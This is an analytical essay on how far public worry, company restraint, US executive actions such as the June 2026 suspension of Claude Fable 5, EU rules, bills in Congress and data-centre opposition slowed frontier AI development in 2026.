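The Mythos delay probably cost the most money. *Mythical monster* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in early April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised that by 10%, four months of delay cost about $1 billion. The 10% is illustrative, and the true cost would be much lower if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone. The company was already growing very fast before it announced Mythos, so it didn't badly need the publicity.

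Anthropic's training delay is the only one backed by a disclosure to investors. The company had told prospective investors in an October document that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But nobody outside the company has seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

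A company's other decisions also matter, because it can give up one lead while building another. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi compares Amodei's list of sacrifices, which includes refusing to sell to companies based in China, with a list by critic Nathan Calvin. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion worth of compute, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

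Some of the warnings clearly weren't advertising. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Their fear seems sincere, though a company can still use its employees' fear to sell its products.

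Investors may react the same way whether or not a warning is sincere. On the morning that Anthropic's delay made headlines, its shares rose about 7%. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the warning may not have caused the rise, but shareholders evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious setback. If warnings raise a company's value, they also make it easier to pay for the compute to train its next model, and a short delay might not offset that.

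## Government limits on AI prompted by feared capabilities

A company that holds back a model can change its mind, and its rivals don't have to join it. A government can bind every company in its territory, so public fear could slow AI much more through the law than through voluntary restraint. For that to happen, voters have to worry, politicians have to act on that worry, and the limits have to cover the work that improves models. Americans have worried about the speed of AI since at least 2023, but the firmest limits their government has set so far delayed two companies' models by two or three weeks.

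### What Americans think of the speed of AI

In an AP-NORC poll of American adults in autumn 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said at about the right speed and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives almost the same figure for too fast, 63%, for February. Only 19% told Pew the pace was about right, probably because Pew also accepted "not sure" as an answer, which 16% gave.

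It is harder to tell whether concern has grown. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of respondents wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up in a July 2023 YouGov poll for a group that favours caution. YouGov asked what people wanted, while AP-NORC asked them to judge the present speed, so the two results don't show a fall in concern. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, which compares the network's own polls over time, reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years.

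At the end of May 2026, 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, but only about half said so in the later AP-NORC poll. Republicans may have become less worried over the summer, moving towards President Trump's view, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people.

Support for stronger action also depends on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the two public appeals against racing ahead, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Fewer might agree if the question mentioned a drawback, such as a new medicine being delayed for years. But in the Fox poll, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach even when the alternative was rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

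### Why politicians can ignore the polls

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. An AP-NORC poll reported in the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* found that about four in ten voters wanted Congress to prioritize new AI laws, while about eight in ten wanted it to prioritize the cost of living.

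The ranking understates AI's importance, because abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) scored about the same, and American politicians pay close attention to both. However, the parties take opposite sides on those issues, while few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. A voter who wants AI development slowed down may therefore not know whom to vote for.

Widespread fear of AI has not by itself led to legal limits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* found that in early 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. At the time, the federal government was trying to stop states from passing AI safety laws.

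### The EU AI Act and ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal regulated particular uses of AI. For example, a program that screens job applicants would count as high-risk and have to meet rules on data, record-keeping and human oversight. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models that customers could adapt to thousands of uses.

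The EU was already considering rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as scrambling to modify the AI Act to deal with generative models. EU governments had discussed such rules since late 2021 and included some in the joint position they adopted on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT was then six days old, so it can't have had much influence on that text.

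ChatGPT probably made the EU's AI rules stricter and more specific. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for companies that build large general models. The final law, which took effect in 2024, requires all such companies to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models used more than 10^25 calculations in training normally also have to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to train or release a model.

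Fear of falling behind led to opposition to the rules even before they passed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect European start-ups. They mostly lost. Two years later, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, from August 2026, because the technical standards were not ready. The delay would weaken the older part of the Act but leave the duties on general-purpose models in force.

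The Act probably has little effect on the pace of frontier AI. The leading companies already test their models for serious risks, and preparing documents costs little compared with training. Italy took more drastic action in March 2023, when its privacy regulator got OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI's research continued during the block.

### The American reversal of June 2026

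The Trump administration took office promising to keep the government out of the AI industry's way, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the administration's change of attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws. Public opinion of AI had been negative for years and didn't change suddenly that spring. Officials seem to have responded to a specific capability that their security experts could understand.

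*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House was ready to sign an AI executive order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but abruptly postponed the signing. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

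The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers and a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models.

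Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, export controls. These normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and software abroad, but giving a foreigner access inside the United States can also count as an export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

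The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could be found with other public models. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate.

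Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

While Fable was offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials had already been seeing previews for a month. On 8 July, Axios reported that they had approved a broad launch. The restricted release lasted two weeks, according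 to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the new arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. The administration finished its framework by early August but kept it secret, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

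Conner had made the full argument two months earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now decides what standards a model has to meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it, though no single step created a licence. After watching officials take a competitor's best model off the market, a company will be reluctant to refuse their next request, even if they call it voluntary.

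The Center for American Progress is close to the Democratic Party, and Conner is a harsh critic of Trump. But a commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Later events also support Conner. In September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes an official who said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

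The administration holds that the system is voluntary and that companies should mostly supervise themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and reviews by their boards (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

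Conner is right that the government can now delay a release without a law authorising it to do so. But unlike an ordinary licence, this system has no published criteria, no deadline for the decision and no way to appeal. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system that Congress had not authorised. The companies complied in June instead of testing that argument in court.

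OpenAI said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

### What three bills in Congress could delay

By September, the heads of several leading companies were asking for AI development to slow down. Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

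Congress had many AI bills but had passed none of the important ones. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote by 17 September. The bills came from a 269-page draft that had to be split up because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much of a company's work they could delay:

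| Bill | Effect on release | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | No limit on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Every advanced model would need approval first | No limit on how fast capabilities grow |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models would have to meet government standards | Government testers would check models before companies used them internally, and the government could limit the growth of capabilities or of the resources behind them |

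The MONITOR Act would give the present system a legal basis. A company could continue to train its next model while it waited for approval of the last one, so the bill would mainly delay customers' access. If reviews took 30 days, the public would get each model a month later, but the laboratories would not necessarily advance more slowly.

The SAFE AI Act could directly affect the pace of AI development. Companies increasingly use new models to do AI research, so requiring a test before internal use would delay that research as well as sales. Suppose a company develops a better internal model every three months and each test takes a month. Its researchers would get each model a month late and lose the extra work the model could have done in that time. A limit on the rate of progress could slow AI development much more. If the government halved that rate, a system that was a year away would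 take two years. However, regulators would need a reliable measure of progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about what to measure.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Eighteen months before these bills appeared, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

The earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would also have applied to AI development, by letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Unlike the revised version, it would have overridden some state laws. Obernolte, the earlier version's lead Republican, has not formally joined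 the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and the MONITOR Act has none.

Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which would make a vote more likely. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. So even a popular limit on development is unlikely to become law soon unless he changes his mind, as he partly did in June.

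### Opposition to data centres

Local governments can limit AI without a national law by refusing to let companies build data centres. Nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, including 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans (WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026)). In the Pew survey, 61% disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them. This opposition gives local politicians a much clearer reason to act than general worry about AI gives members of Congress.

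Most of this opposition is about noise, the environment and electricity use, rather than fear of what AI can do. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects has grown over the past year. But distrust of AI probably makes people less willing to accept the noise.

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion worth blocked or delayed in the next three months. These totals overstate the loss of computing power. They include projects that went ahead later, and a developer who can't build in one town may build in the next. Planned spending on a large site also covers many years.

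Opposition to data centres could still slow AI more than June's release limits did, because it affects compute. Suppose compute accounts for 60% of progress, as in the earlier examples, and local opposition cuts the growth of compute by a tenth. Overall progress would be 6% slower, and a system five years away would arrive about four months late. Nobody knows whether the true reduction is close to a tenth. Companies can build data centres abroad or in states that welcome them, though finding enough electricity may take time.

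The companies and the administration are trying to reduce the opposition. In March, seven large technology companies promised to pay for the power plants and other infrastructure their data centres need, so that households would not have to. The promise is voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If it works, it will remove one of the main objections without making anyone less afraid of AI, and building could speed up again. More towns and states may stop construction, as some already have, if companies break the promise.

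### Delayed releases and lost research

The American actions of June and July delayed access to two companies' models by two or three weeks, but there is little evidence that they prevented any training. The order to Anthropic covered existing models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, about 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for government review and released it later in the year. Its pretraining loss also kept falling at the faster rate that began in February.

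The June order may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because it barred the company's foreign employees from using the two models. METR's estimate implies that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If every researcher had lost all AI tools for 19 days, the company would have lost about eight days of progress. Only some of them lost access, and they could still use older models, so the real loss was probably a few days at most.

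Anthropic also lost some sales. At its April revenue rate, it would have earned about $1.6 billion in total over 19 days, but it lost only part of that because its other models stayed on sale.

Uncertainty could have a longer effect than the shutdown. The Atlantic Council warns that the government can now suspend a company's main product with little notice, for reasons the public has never seen. That could make investors more cautious, as changing safety rules did with nuclear power. But Anthropic sold shares to the public less than five months after the shutdown ended, so this doesn't seem to have happened so far.

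Companies might also keep their best models to themselves for longer as a result. They could still use an unreleased model to help build the next one, without risking a scandal with customers.

### How competition with China limits what governments will do

Administration officials usually cite China as the reason for not slowing AI down. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the White House task force on AI, said in October that there was "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would continue if the United States slowed down. Trump has said that China "could not be happier" about opposition to data centres.

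The argument has some merit. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese laboratories were six or seven months behind American ones, so the United States could lose its lead if its government stopped training for a year. The government can much more easily accept a delay of a few weeks, or a limit that China also has to obey. The limits of 2026 fit this pattern, since the longest lasted 19 days. But Trump also dislikes regulation in general and doesn't believe that AI will take over, so he might have refused to go further even if China had no AI industry.

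Fear of foreign rivals can also lead to limits. The June order barred foreigners from using Fable but did not restrict training. A government that fears China has reason both to control who uses its companies' best models and to want the next model sooner.

RANE argues that such controls could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A foreign business that lost access to Fable overnight has good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. But the controls would also leave Chinese laboratories with fewer American models to learn from.

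American voters seem less worried about China than their government is. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did, which may help explain why a Republican administration gives it so much weight.

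An agreement with China would answer the objection. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. According to a headline in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping have discussed AI and agreed on the need for safety measures. Each country would want a way to check the other's compliance before accepting a real limit on training.
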